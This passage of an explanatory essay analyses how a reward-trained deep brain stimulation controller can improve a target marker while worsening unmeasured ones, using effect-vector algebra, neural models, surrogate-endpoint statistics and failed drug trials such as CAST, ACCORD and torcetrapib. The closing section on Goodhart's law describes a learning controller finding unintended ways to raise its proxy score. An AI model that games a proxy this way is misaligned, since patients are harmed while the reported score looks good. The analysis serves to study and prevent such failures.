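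Now take two markers that the reward leaves out:

$$U_A=10-2x_1+3x_2,\qquad U_B=10-2x_1+5x_2$$

At the settings the agent chooses, $U_A$ falls to 9 and $U_B$ rises to 11. The first setting lowers both exactly as it lowers the target, and the second raises both. They differ only because the second setting raises $U_B$ more.

A general rule lies behind these numbers. The *effect vector* of a marker lists how far one unit of each setting lowers it. The target has the effect vector $t=(2,1)$, $U_A$ has $(2,-3)$ and $U_B$ has $(2,-5)$. With the cost above, the agent's choice is always $x=t$, so an unrewarded marker with effect vector $u$ changes by

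$$\Delta U=-(t_1u_1+t_2u_2)$$

The sum in brackets is the inner product of the two vectors, which is positive when they are less than 90 degrees apart. For $U_A$ it is $4-3=1$, so the marker falls by 1. For $U_B$ it is $4-5=-1$, so the marker rises by 1.

We could not infer any of this from the target marker's value alone. The settings $(2.5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ also bring the target to 5, but $U_A$ is 5 at the first and 25 at the second.

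The cost of stimulation helps to decide which pair the agent picks. If the first setting becomes four times as expensive, the cost is

$$C=\tfrac12\left(4x_1^2+x_2^2\right)$$

and the agent now chooses $(0.5,1)$. The target still falls, to 8, but $U_A$ rises to 12. The patient, the two markers and the weight on the target are all unchanged. When setting $i$ has cost weight $c_i$, the rule becomes

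$$\Delta U=-\left(\frac{t_1u_1}{c_1}+\frac{t_2u_2}{c_2}\right)$$

For $U_A$, raising $c_1$, the weight on one setting, by a third to $4/3$ turns joint suppression into no change, and any further increase does harm.

Designers of brain stimulators do set such penalties. Carter and colleagues penalized frequency much more heavily than current. A designer who cared more about the battery might penalize current more heavily. Both choices are reasonable, but two agents rewarded for suppressing the same marker could then push another marker in opposite directions.

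This reversal cannot happen if the settings affect both markers only by lowering $D$. The two effect vectors are then multiples of each other, so every term in the sum is positive and no choice of costs can change the sign. Any two settings with the same value of $T$ must also have the same value of $U$, so a practical test is to find two settings that match on $T$ and compare their values of $U$. If these differ by more than the noise, the settings affect at least one marker by some means other than lowering $D$.

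The example assumes a linear system, but the brain is nonlinear, so the effect vectors change as the settings change. The rule therefore holds only for small steps from the current settings, and a marker that improves with the first step may worsen with later steps.

### How high-frequency stimulation restores the relay

In Parkinson's disease, a good candidate for the shared process is unsteady inhibition of the thalamus. Each thalamic cell in Rubin and Terman's model receives inhibition from eight pallidal cells. In the healthy state, the eight fire independently, and their total inhibition stays at about 0.15 in the model's units of conductance. In the parkinsonian state, they burst together, and the total swings between zero and about 0.26. Stimulation at roughly 167 pulses a second holds it near 0.45. Under stimulation, the thalamic cell relays signals well, even though it is inhibited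 more strongly than a parkinsonian cell typically is at the height of a burst.

The harm comes from inhibition repeatedly switching on and off. When inhibition begins, the cell's slow calcium current is unavailable, so a cortical pulse that would normally trigger a spike fails to do so. As the inhibition continues, the current recovers and the cell may start responding again. When the inhibition lifts, the recovered current makes the cell fire a burst of spikes. The burst exhausts the current, so the cell misses the next pulse when inhibition returns. Under constant inhibition, even if it is strong, the current settles at a steady level and each cortical pulse produces one spike.

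Dorval and colleagues measured this in their simulations, where the variance of the pallidal output accounted for 87 to 97% of the changes in relay errors, far more than its average did. Steadiness would also explain why surgically destroying the same overactive region gives patients relief similar to that from stimulation. Surgery silences the cells and stimulation makes them fire faster, but both stop the inhibition from fluctuating.

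The bursts that cause these relay errors also raise conductance power and beta power. A train of pulses that replaces the bursts with regular firing should therefore lower all three markers, which would explain most of what Carter and colleagues observed.

Recordings from living brains support parts of this chain. *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation increases pallidal firing rate and regularity* (Reese, Leblois and colleagues, 2011) reports single-neuron recordings from one patient. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus raised the firing rate in both parts of the pallidum, with responses locked to the pulses. In *Thalamocortical relay fidelity varies across subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation protocols*, Guo, Rubin and colleagues (2008) fed pallidal recordings from monkeys into a model of thalamic cells. The relay improved with recordings made under stimulation strong enough to relieve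 symptoms, but not with those made under weaker stimulation. The real pallidal recordings make this better evidence than a wholly simulated circuit, though the thalamic response was still simulated.

The shared process may also extend beyond the pallidum. Müller and Robinson (2018), in *Suppression of Parkinsonian Beta Oscillations by Deep Brain Stimulation*, modelled the cortex, thalamus and basal ganglia as connected loops in which beta activity builds up by resonance. Stimulating either the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus lowered peak beta power at both sites. If their model is right, which of the two sites a controller's reward measures should matter little, at least for the beta band.

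The effect of stimulation on relay errors depends on its frequency. Stimulation above 100 Hz reduces the errors, but when Rubin and Terman stimulated their model at 25 Hz, the relay made more errors than with no stimulation. The bursts continued and grew longer, which prolonged the periods of strong inhibition. An agent that raised the frequency from zero in small steps would therefore make the relay worse before making it better.

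### Where the shared process ends

Stimulation does not undo the disease in this model. The parameters that represent it keep their diseased values, and the relay fails again soon after the pulses stop. The treatment intervenes partway along a chain:

dopamine loss → synchronised bursts → unsteady inhibition → relay errors

Markers at or after the point in the causal chain where stimulation acts can improve together. Markers earlier in the chain, such as the dopamine level, would not be expected to change, and neither would signs of the disease that arise on a separate branch. Two markers that both track Parkinson's disease will therefore not necessarily be suppressed together, because both need to depend on the link that the stimulation alters.

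The stimulated circuit also differs from a healthy one. *Investigating irregularly patterned deep brain stimulation signal design using biophysical models* reports that healthy pallidal neurons fire irregularly, whereas stimulated neurons tend to lock to the pulses and gain power in a narrow band around the stimulation frequency. *Deep brain stimulation for movement disorder treatment* describes the same pattern in animal experiments by McConnell and colleagues, where slow oscillations weakened while oscillations at the stimulation frequency grew. A marker that measures only slow oscillations would show an improvement, but a marker of total oscillation might not.

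Rubin and Terman found a lower error index in their stimulated model than in their healthy one. They ran 20 two-second trials in each state, with cortical pulses at irregular intervals. The healthy model missed the fewest pulses, but it more often fired several spikes in response to one, which raised its error index. A reward based on the error index alone would therefore score the stimulated model as healthier than the model without the disease.

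Jovanov and colleagues' irregular pulse train, described earlier, brought the error index into the healthy range but left beta power close to its untreated level, although both are markers of the same circuit. If both depended only on one shared process, a healthy value of one would imply a healthy value of the other, so in that model at least one of them must also depend on something else.

The finding is hard to reconcile with Dorval and colleagues' simulations, in which irregular high-frequency stimulation failed to reduce relay errors. The gaps between pulses may explain the difference. *Investigating irregularly patterned deep brain stimulation signal design* links the weakness of random trains to occasional long gaps, and its own design prevents them by shifting each pulse by only a small random amount. *Temporally optimized patterned stimulation (TOPS®) as a therapy* reports that,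 in patients, random trains relieved slowness less than regular trains with the same high average frequency. Two trains can therefore have the same average frequency, the number a clinician would normally read off the device, and still differ in their effects.

Stimulation can also act through side paths, because current spreads to tissue near the electrode. *Nonlinear dynamics and multiscale mechanisms of deep brain stimulation* reviews evidence that stimulation can silence the bodies of nearby cells while activating the fibres that enter and leave the region, so its effects may extend beyond that region.

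A clear example comes from dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions that surgeons also treat by stimulating the globus pallidus internus. *Bradykinesia induced by pallidal neurostimulation in dystonia* reports on two groups of patients, 55 studied retrospectively and 11 prospectively. Between 60 and 72% of them developed slowness of movement, a main symptom of Parkinson's disease, as a side effect. The region associated with slowness was towards the back and outer side of the nucleus, separate from the regions associated with relief of dystonia. Longer pulses also raised the risk.

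This closely resembles the example with two settings. Suppose $x_1$ is the current at a contact in the beneficial region and $x_2$ is the current at a contact near the harmful one. A controller rewarded only for reducing dystonia would use both if both helped. If $x_1$ carried a larger penalty, perhaps because that contact drained the battery faster, the controller would shift towards $x_2$ and slow the patient down. In cross-validation, the anatomical map explained only 16% of the variation in slowness between patients, so avoiding the harmful region should help on average but may not help a particular patient.

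### When averaging hides a rhythm

Two markers can also separate because of how someone calculates them. Suppose ten neurons oscillate at 20 Hz, in the middle of the beta band, and each runs a tenth of a cycle (5 milliseconds) ahead of the one before:

$$v_k(t)=\cos\left(2\pi\cdot 20\,t+\frac{2\pi k}{10}\right),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,9$$

Every neuron has a partner exactly half a cycle away, so their signals cancel and the average of all ten is zero at every moment. The mean signal therefore has no beta power, even though each neuron has as much as it would if all ten oscillated in step.

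In general, for neurons with the same frequency and strength,

$$P_{\text{mean}}=R^2\,P_{\text{single}},\qquad R=\left|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{i\varphi_k}\right|$$

where $\varphi_k$ is the phase of neuron $k$ and $R$ runs from 0 (complete cancellation) to 1 (perfect synchrony). Partial spreading already has a large effect. If the ten neurons start in step and stimulation spreads them evenly across half a cycle, at intervals of 2.5 milliseconds, $R$ drops to 0.64 and the power of the mean signal falls by 59%, although no neuron oscillates any less. With random phases, $R^2$ averages $1/n$, so a large population cancels almost completely while a model with ten cells still keeps about a tenth of the power.

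Carter and colleagues measured beta power neuron by neuron, so phase shifts cannot explain the fall they reported. Phase shifts could, however, explain a fall in the summed signal from a patient's electrode. The same stimulation could therefore lower beta power in the implant's reading but not in the simulator's, or the reverse.

This cancellation occurs partially in Rubin and Terman's parkinsonian state, where the subthalamic neurons divide into two clusters that fire out of phase. If the clusters were equal in size and exactly half a cycle apart, and the neurons burst at 8 Hz, the mean signal would lose its 8 Hz component but keep its 16 Hz component. An electrode would then pick up a beta rhythm from cells bursting at half that rate.

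The better measure of the patient's condition depends on how the pallidal neurons connect to thalamic cells. If a thalamic cell adds up inhibition from all ten neurons, their evenly spread rhythms sum to a constant and the relay should work, so beta power in the mean signal would be the better measure. If the cell takes its input from a single pallidal neuron, it still receives the full rhythm, and the measure based on single neurons is better.

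Researchers also disagree about which of these changes stimulation produces. Wilson, Beverlin and Netoff (2011), in *Chaotic decorrelation of Globus Pallidus by periodic forcing*, note that pallidal neurons normally fire independently but in Parkinson's disease burst 5 to 10 times a second in close correlation. They suggest that stimulation may work by breaking up this correlation, whereas in Rubin and Terman's account it drives the cells into steady firing. If loss of correlation were the whole effect, the mean signal would improve much more than the signals of single neurons. The pulse-locked responses in Reese and colleagues' patient fit Rubin and Terman's account more easily, but one patient is not enough to settle the question. It could be settled by recording many single neurons and the field potential at the same time, with stimulation on and off.

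The choice of simulator can settle the question in advance. Kuzmina, Kriukov and colleagues (2025), in *Neurophysiologically Realistic Environment for Comparing Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Algorithms*, consider earlier models such as So's over-simplified and built a training environment with electrode drift, noise and differences between patients. To keep it fast, they reduced each neuron $j$ to a phase $\theta_j$, which advances at the rate

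$$\dot\theta_j=\omega_j+A\,V(\theta_j)+\frac{K}{N}\sum_{k}w_{jk}\sin(\theta_k-\theta_j)$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the neuron's natural frequency, $A\,V(\theta_j)$ is the effect of a pulse of amplitude $A$, and $K$ and $w_{jk}$ set how strongly the $N$ neurons influence one another. Stimulation can shift a neuron's timing, but the equation has no variable for the size of its oscillation. An agent trained in this environment can learn to spread out the neurons' timing or disturb their rhythm, but not to make each neuron oscillate less. A fall in the simulated field potential is therefore little evidence that single neurons in a patient would oscillate less.

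The two measures constrain each other in one direction only. If $\hat v_k(f)$ is the Fourier transform of neuron $k$, then at every frequency

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\hat v_k(f)\right|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\hat v_k(f)\right|$$

The left side is the strength of the mean signal, and the right side is the quantity that Carter and colleagues integrate to get beta power. A controller that drives the right side to nearly zero must also bring the left side down. A controller rewarded for lowering the left side may not lower the right side, because the left side also falls when the signals being averaged cancel out.

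A partial reduction in either marker does not guarantee a reduction in the other. If ten neurons whose signals had cancelled out each lost half their amplitude but became synchronized, the average single-neuron amplitude would halve while the mean signal rose from zero. A controller that learns inside a patient would normally have to use the mean signal, which can fall because the neurons' signals cancel out.

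## Drugs that corrected one marker: which other outcomes followed

Drug developers, much like designers of learned controllers, must choose between measuring a marker and waiting for the outcome itself. A trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths takes thousands of patients and several years, whereas cholesterol responds to a drug within weeks. Investigators therefore often rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker used in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. In some large trials, they randomly assigned patients to receive the drug or not and recorded both the marker and the outcome. Because treatment did not depend on how ill the patients were, the results can be used to distinguish a shared process from a bypass or a side path.

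### Prentice's criterion

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) accepts a marker as a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on the marker is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the true outcome. This is stricter than the earlier practice of defending a surrogate mainly by its correlation with the outcome and a plausible biological mechanism.

Let $x$ be the treatment a patient receives and $S(t)$ the history of the marker up to time $t$. The hazard $\lambda(t)$ is the rate at which patients who have so far escaped the outcome, say death, experience it at time $t$. Prentice's central condition is

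$$\lambda(t\mid S(t),x)=\lambda(t\mid S(t))$$

This means that once we know a patient's marker history, also knowing the treatment doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Prentice also requires that the marker predict the outcome, and that the treatment's effects on the marker not offset each other so exactly that average risk stays the same.

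Averaging the condition over all marker histories gives

$$\lambda(t\mid x)=E\left[\lambda(t\mid S(t))\mid x\right]$$

The treatment now affects risk only by changing marker histories. Two treatments that produce the same histories must produce the same risk, so a drug cannot harm patients without changing the marker.

Correlation is a much weaker guarantee than the criterion. Under a bypass, where treatment lowers the marker without reducing the illness, the marker can track severity perfectly until treatment begins. Suppose one patient has a severity of 5 and is untreated, while another has a severity of 8 and receives three units of treatment. Both have a target marker of 5, but the second is sicker. The criterion fails because knowing who was treated helps predict the patients' outlook even when their markers are known. With a shared process, the three units would have reduced the illness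 itself to 5, and the two patients would have the same outlook.

A marker can meet the criterion for one treatment and fail it for another. Prentice gave the example of blood pressure, which might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates, and cited a large prevention trial in which blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol improved but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected.

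A marker that meets the criterion still may not cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criterion ignores common causes of the marker and the outcome, and that comparing patients who happen to share a marker value differs from setting the marker to that value by experiment. Checking the criterion also requires a trial that recorded both the marker and the outcome, and by then the investigators already know what that treatment does to patients.

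### How a better marker can accompany more deaths

In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the marker on average and improving the marker improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) takes this definition from Chen and colleagues.

Suppose 1,000 patients receive a drug and 1,000 do not. Without the drug, 10% of patients with a high marker die, compared with 2% of those with a low marker. The drug moves most patients into the low group, but it also raises the risk of death by six percentage points for everyone who takes it, through a mechanism that doesn't involve the marker.

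| | Untreated: patients | Untreated: deaths | Treated: patients | Treated: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 500 | 50 | 100 | 16 |
| Low marker | 500 | 10 | 900 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 88 |

In both groups, patients with a low marker have a risk of death eight percentage points lower than patients with a high marker. Moving 400 patients from high to low therefore prevents 32 deaths, but the side path adds 60, so deaths rise by 28. The second row shows that Prentice's condition fails, because patients with a low marker die at a rate of 2% without the drug and 8% with it.

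The paradox can also occur when the drug affects survival only through the marker. Suppose all 1,000 patients start with a marker value of 5. In 900 of them, the drug lowers the marker to 4. Each unit adds one percentage point to their risk of death, so the drug prevents nine deaths. In the other 100, the drug raises the marker to 6. These patients are frail, and each unit adds 20 points to their risk, so the drug causes 20 deaths. Overall, the drug lowers the average marker from 5 to 4.2 but causes 11 more deaths than it prevents, even though a higher marker is harmful for every patient.

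*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. For a marker that is better when lower, they read as follows:

- within each treatment group, patients with higher values do worse;
- for any threshold, no larger share of treated than of untreated patients lies above it;
- at any given marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

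The first example violates the third condition. The second example violates the second condition, because 100 treated patients end up above 5 and no untreated patient does. Investigators can check the second condition from marker data alone, but checking the third again requires outcomes under the new treatment. Another approach is to bound the share of individuals who could be harmed despite a favourable marker, which Ma and colleagues did in 2021, according to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026).

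*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* summarises a different approach called *principal surrogacy*, which classifies each patient by the marker values they would have with and without the treatment. A good surrogate must predict the outcome well in future trials and satisfy *causal necessity*, which means that treatment changes the outcome only in patients whose marker it changes. Suppose the 500 untreated patients in the table with a low marker would also have had a low marker on the drug. The drug would then raise their deaths from 10 to 40 without changing their marker, so causal necessity would fail. Each patient is either treated or untreated, so researchers have to estimate the other marker value with a model.

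### Suppressed arrhythmias

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress those beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was the first large test of whether that saved lives.

The trial's investigators first tried up to three drugs on each patient. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), one of the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia on a portable heart monitor in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned those patients to either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, were 3.6 times as common with the drugs as with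 a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial but continued with the third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they did so until it too caused excess cardiac deaths, in the first two weeks of treatment.

Before the comparison began, a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in every patient included. The deaths therefore can't be explained by initial non-responders hidden in an average, although some patients may have stopped responding later.

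The drugs most likely caused harm through an effect separate from the one on the marker. They block sodium channels, which slows the electrical signal as it spreads through the heart muscle. Muscle that is short of blood already conducts slowly, and further slowing can let the signal circle back and start a lethal rhythm. If so, the drugs should have done the most harm in patients at risk of another shortage of blood. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports this pattern, with a relative risk of 8.7 in patients whose heart attack was of the type that tends to leave more vulnerable muscle (non-Q-wave), and 1.7 in the others. About 21% of patients had a cardiac event within a year whether or not they took the drugs, but more of those events were fatal on the drugs, 55 against 17. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports supporting evidence from experiments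 on dogs. In dogs with an acute shortage of blood to the heart, flecainide provoked arrhythmias at concentrations within the normal treatment range, roughly 20 times lower than those needed in dogs whose heart attack had healed.

Because patients were randomised, the drugs almost certainly caused the deaths. It is less certain that they did so through their effect on heart muscle with a poor blood supply. The evidence for that is a subgroup comparison and experiments on dogs, though these agree with each other and with the drugs' pharmacology. The result also applies only to a limited group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors were wrong to extend it from recent heart attack survivors to people with other kinds of heart disease.

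### Blood sugar and the suspicion of overshoot

Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with higher blood sugar have more heart attacks. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering blood sugar to near normal would prevent them. The marker was glycated haemoglobin, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, report on 10,251 patients with heart disease or a high risk of it. Half were treated to bring their glycated hemoglobin, a measure of average blood glucose, below 6%, and the other half had a target of 7 to 7.9%. Within a year the median was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. Slightly fewer patients in the intensive group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes (352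 against 371), a difference that chance could explain. But more died from any cause (257 against 203), and the investigators ended intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years.

*The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* (Bonds, Miller and colleagues, 2010) found that severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar, which can kill) did not appear to account for the excess deaths in the intensive group. Patients in that group needed help for severe hypoglycaemia about three times as often as those in the standard group, but the reviewers attributed only one of 451 deaths definitely to it. Among patients who never had a severe episode, 4.7% died in the intensive group and 3.6% in the standard group. Among patients who did have one, mortality was lower in the intensive group, at 6.5% against 8.2%. The analysis can miss episodes that nobody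 noticed, for instance during sleep, and patients who suffer severe episodes differ from those who don't. The results therefore weaken the explanation that lowering blood sugar too far caused the excess deaths, but don't rule it out.

A second analysis, *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (2010), gives stronger evidence against the overshoot explanation. The extra risk under intensive treatment was associated with glycated haemoglobin that stayed above 7%, and lower average levels were associated with lower mortality. The patients at higher risk seem to have been those whose blood sugar did not fall despite intensive treatment.

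That pattern has two possible explanations. Resistant patients may have received more and more drugs, which harmed them through effects other than lower blood sugar, perhaps including weight gain, since gains of more than 10 kilograms were more common in the intensive group. Or resistance to treatment may be a sign of more severe illness, which intensive treatment made worse in some way that nobody has identified. The trial compared two treatment strategies and let doctors combine drugs freely, so its data cannot separate the effect of the blood sugar level from the effect of the treatment used to reach it, and the explanation is less certain than for the other two failures described here.

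### Torcetrapib and two kinds of cholesterol

Higher HDL cholesterol is associated with fewer heart attacks, and higher LDL cholesterol with more. Torcetrapib improves both markers by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, reported by Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, 15,067 patients received the cholesterol drug atorvastatin either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14 to 119%). *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports 49 cardiovascular deaths with torcetrapib and 35 without it, and 40 and 20 deaths, respectively,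 from other causes.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. It raises blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP, so this effect does not depend on the drug's intended target. According to *Obicetrapib*, a review of the drug class, none of the later CETP inhibitors shares the features that caused it.

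It is harder to show that torcetrapib's effects on blood pressure and aldosterone caused the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), notes that patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality than those with smaller rises. A rise in aldosterone, which lowers potassium, fits the deaths better. Barter and colleagues found more deaths among torcetrapib patients whose potassium fell by more than the median, though they looked for this only after seeing the results.

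*High-Density Lipoprotein* rejects the side path as an explanation for torcetrapib's harm. If higher HDL should have cut mortality by 75% and lower LDL should have cut it by another 25%, and mortality instead rose by 25%, then the side path would have had to add about 125 points, which seems absurd. But most of that total comes from the assumed benefit of HDL. If raising HDL does nothing, the side path would need to account for a much smaller increase. Dalcetrapib supports this reading, since it raised HDL without raising blood pressure and did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. Torcetrapib therefore probably raised HDL by a bypass, which would explain the missing benefit, and caused harm separately, most plausibly through the hormonal side path.

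### Why LDL cholesterol earned its standing

The evidence is stronger for LDL than for HDL, and some of it comes from trials of CETP inhibitors. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* reports on the REVEAL trial, in which 30,449 patients already on atorvastatin took either anacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, or a placebo for a median of 4.1 years. Major coronary events occurred in 10.8% of the anacetrapib group and 11.8% of the placebo group. Anacetrapib roughly doubled HDL and lowered LDL more modestly. The relative reduction in events of about 9% is close to what the fall in LDL alone would predict, and *The importance of LDL-C lowering in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease prevention* also attributes the benefit to LDL.

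Most of the evidence comes from drugs that do not target CETP. Statins reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe reduces its absorption from the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver remove it from the blood. All three prevent heart attacks. Across 26 statin trials with about 170,000 patients, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cut major vascular events by about a fifth, and the other two types of drug had broadly similar results. If each drug worked through a separate effect unrelated to LDL, there would be no reason for the benefits to track the fall in LDL.

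Genetic studies can test whether changing a marker changes outcomes without using a drug. People who inherit variants that lower LDL for life have fewer heart attacks, but some variants that raise HDL don't protect against them. People inherit these variants more or less at random, so the variants change the marker almost independently of how ill people are.

Drugs that lower LDL have not always improved outcomes. Evacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, lowered LDL but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events. Its trial lasted only about two years, and apolipoprotein B, which reflects the number of harmful particles rather than the cholesterol they carry, fell less than LDL did. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, but its trial ended with more deaths among patients taking the drug. LDL is a trusted marker for treatments that act mainly by removing LDL particles, but a new drug that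 lowers it still needs its own safety trial.

### Amyloid antibodies and the markers that followed

Alzheimer's disease offers the closest example of a drug correcting one sign of a disease and improving several others with it. Patients accumulate plaques of a protein called amyloid between their brain cells, and later tangles of another protein, tau, inside them. Antibodies such as lecanemab and donanemab bind to amyloid and help the body clear it. Their trials also used blood tests and scans to track several markers that no drug in the trials targeted directly.

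| Marker or outcome | What it reflects | Change compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid plaque (brain scan) | the drug's target | large fall |
| Phosphorylated tau (blood) | altered tau, closely tied to plaque | fell |
| GFAP (blood) | reaction of astrocytes, the brain's support cells | fell |
| NfL (blood) | damage to nerve fibres | rose less |
| Whole-brain volume (scan) | loss of tissue, among other things | shrank faster |
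| Cognition and daily function | what patients and families notice | declined slightly more slowly, or no clear difference |

The blood results come from *Translating blood-based biomarkers into Alzheimer’s disease clinical practice*, which covers trials of several antibodies. The markers fell together in these patients, probably because plaque irritates astrocytes, which then promote changes in tau. *Moderating effects of plasma glial fibrillary acidic protein* supports this explanation with observations from two groups of patients. One patient, a 69-year-old man, had a lot of amyloid but little GFAP, and his phosphorylated tau was lower than his plaque would suggest. This pattern fits the explanation, but a single case proves nothing, and observational data of this kind cannot establish the order of events.

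The chain also makes the joint fall less informative. If phosphorylated tau and GFAP in the blood largely reflect the brain's response to plaque, their fall confirms that the plaque has gone but is weaker evidence about the rest of the disease. A similar doubt applies to the two pallidal signals in Carter and colleagues' simulation, because both are computed from the same ten neurons.

Lecanemab reduced amyloid plaque much more than it slowed cognitive decline. In Clarity AD, its main trial, 1,795 patients took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. The drug reduced plaque by about 70%. On an 18-point dementia scale, treated patients worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66, so the drug slowed the decline by 27%. Researchers disagree about whether families would notice a difference of less than half a point. The 2026 Cochrane review pooled 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342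 participants and judged the effects on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months to be "trivial", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*. The review also found a probable small increase in the risk of brain swelling. An average over so many trials can understate what the most effective antibodies do. For a similar reason, *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* covers only four newer drugs, with 7,695 participants, and describes their efficacy and safety as still in dispute.

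The dispute has continued through 2026. The World Alzheimer Report credits the new drugs with modestly slowing early decline, according to *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes* (Cassella, 2026). *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) reported that lecanemab's effect may last five years. *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drugs Are a Bust* (Simons, 2026), published by an outlet that campaigns against much of psychiatric drug treatment, described a study that casts doubt on any meaningful long-term change. All participants in Clarity AD could take lecanemab after 18 months, so the trial's later years lack a placebo group that could settle the disagreement.

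Smaller brains go with worse dementia, yet the table shows that treated patients lost slightly more brain volume than those on placebo. Some researchers think the extra shrinkage comes from clearing plaque and the inflammation around it, and is harmless. Others worry that it reflects real loss of tissue. If the first group is right, shrinkage still tracks decline in untreated patients, but the extra shrinkage under the drug does not indicate further decline. Brain volume would then fail Prentice's criterion without any harm to patients.

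Targeting tau gave a different pattern. *Safety and immunogenicity of two Tau-targeting active immunotherapies, ACI-35.030 and JACI-35.054* reports an early trial of two vaccines against phosphorylated tau. With one vaccine, a form of phosphorylated tau in the blood fell at several visits, but amyloid, GFAP and NfL showed no consistent change. This would be expected if tau lies downstream of amyloid and astrocytes, because correcting it would not change the earlier steps. But the trial was small and may have missed modest changes in the other markers, and the tau comparisons were post hoc.

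### What carries over to a controller that adjusts treatment continually

Most patients in these trials took a fixed or slowly changing dose, whereas a controller adjusts the dose in response to the marker. This adjustment does not prevent a drug from causing harm through effects the marker doesn't capture. In CAST, investigators fitted the drug to each patient by monitoring the marker, much as a controller would. The drugs suppressed the marker, but more patients died on them than on placebo.

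Feedback can even concentrate the harm. Suppose a marker starts at 10, each unit of treatment lowers it by $r$, and a controller keeps raising the dose until the marker reaches 5. The dose it settles on is

$$x=\frac{5}{r}$$

A responsive patient with $r=2.5$ receives two units and a resistant one with $r=0.5$ receives ten. Any harm proportional to the dose is then five times as large in the resistant patient, although both have the same marker value. This is one possible reading of ACCORD, and it would be a reason to cap the dose however far the marker remains from its target. Strict control of blood sugar in intensive care is even more like a controller, because staff adjust an insulin drip after frequent readings. *Evolving Pandemic Diabetic Nephropathy* reports that in the NICE-SUGAR trial, 27.9% of patients under strict control died within 90 days, against 24.9% under conventional control.

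Prentice's criterion carries over too, with a complication. If a policy $\pi$ computes the dose from the marker history alone, two patients with the same history always get the same dose. Data from one such controller therefore cannot reveal whether the dose matters beyond the marker. Researchers need at least two policies, and the condition becomes

$$\lambda(t\mid S(t),\pi_1)=\lambda(t\mid S(t),\pi_2)$$

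A marker's validation holds only for the treatments compared, so if a controller can choose among many settings, the marker needs to be validated for every setting the controller might choose. Retraining the controller with a different penalty can change the treatment enough that the marker needs to be validated again, as it would for a new drug.

The drug trials measured outcomes such as death, which is irreversible, and heart disease, which takes years to develop, but tremor and slowness often respond to stimulation within minutes or hours. A researcher can switch one patient between two settings several times, in random order, and record symptoms and unrewarded markers each time, which was impossible for survival in the torcetrapib trial. Designers of stimulators therefore have little excuse for relying on the target marker alone when outcomes are quick and reversible. They also can't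 use the three failed trials to estimate how often such failures occur, because these trials are famous for having gone wrong.

Slow harms are still as hard to detect as they are with drugs. Intensive treatment in ACCORD caused about one extra death per hundred patients over three and a half years, and detecting this took more than 10,000 patients. In a trial of 68 patients, the size of the adaptive brain stimulation study, the same excess would be less than one death.

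## What Goodhart's law predicts for a controller that maximises a proxy

The drug trials tested a few treatments chosen in advance. A learning controller tries thousands of actions and moves towards whichever score best, so it is more likely to find a treatment that improves the marker in an unintended way. Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in a 1975 essay on British monetary policy. He observed that a reliable pattern in data tends to break down once someone uses it to control the system that produced it.

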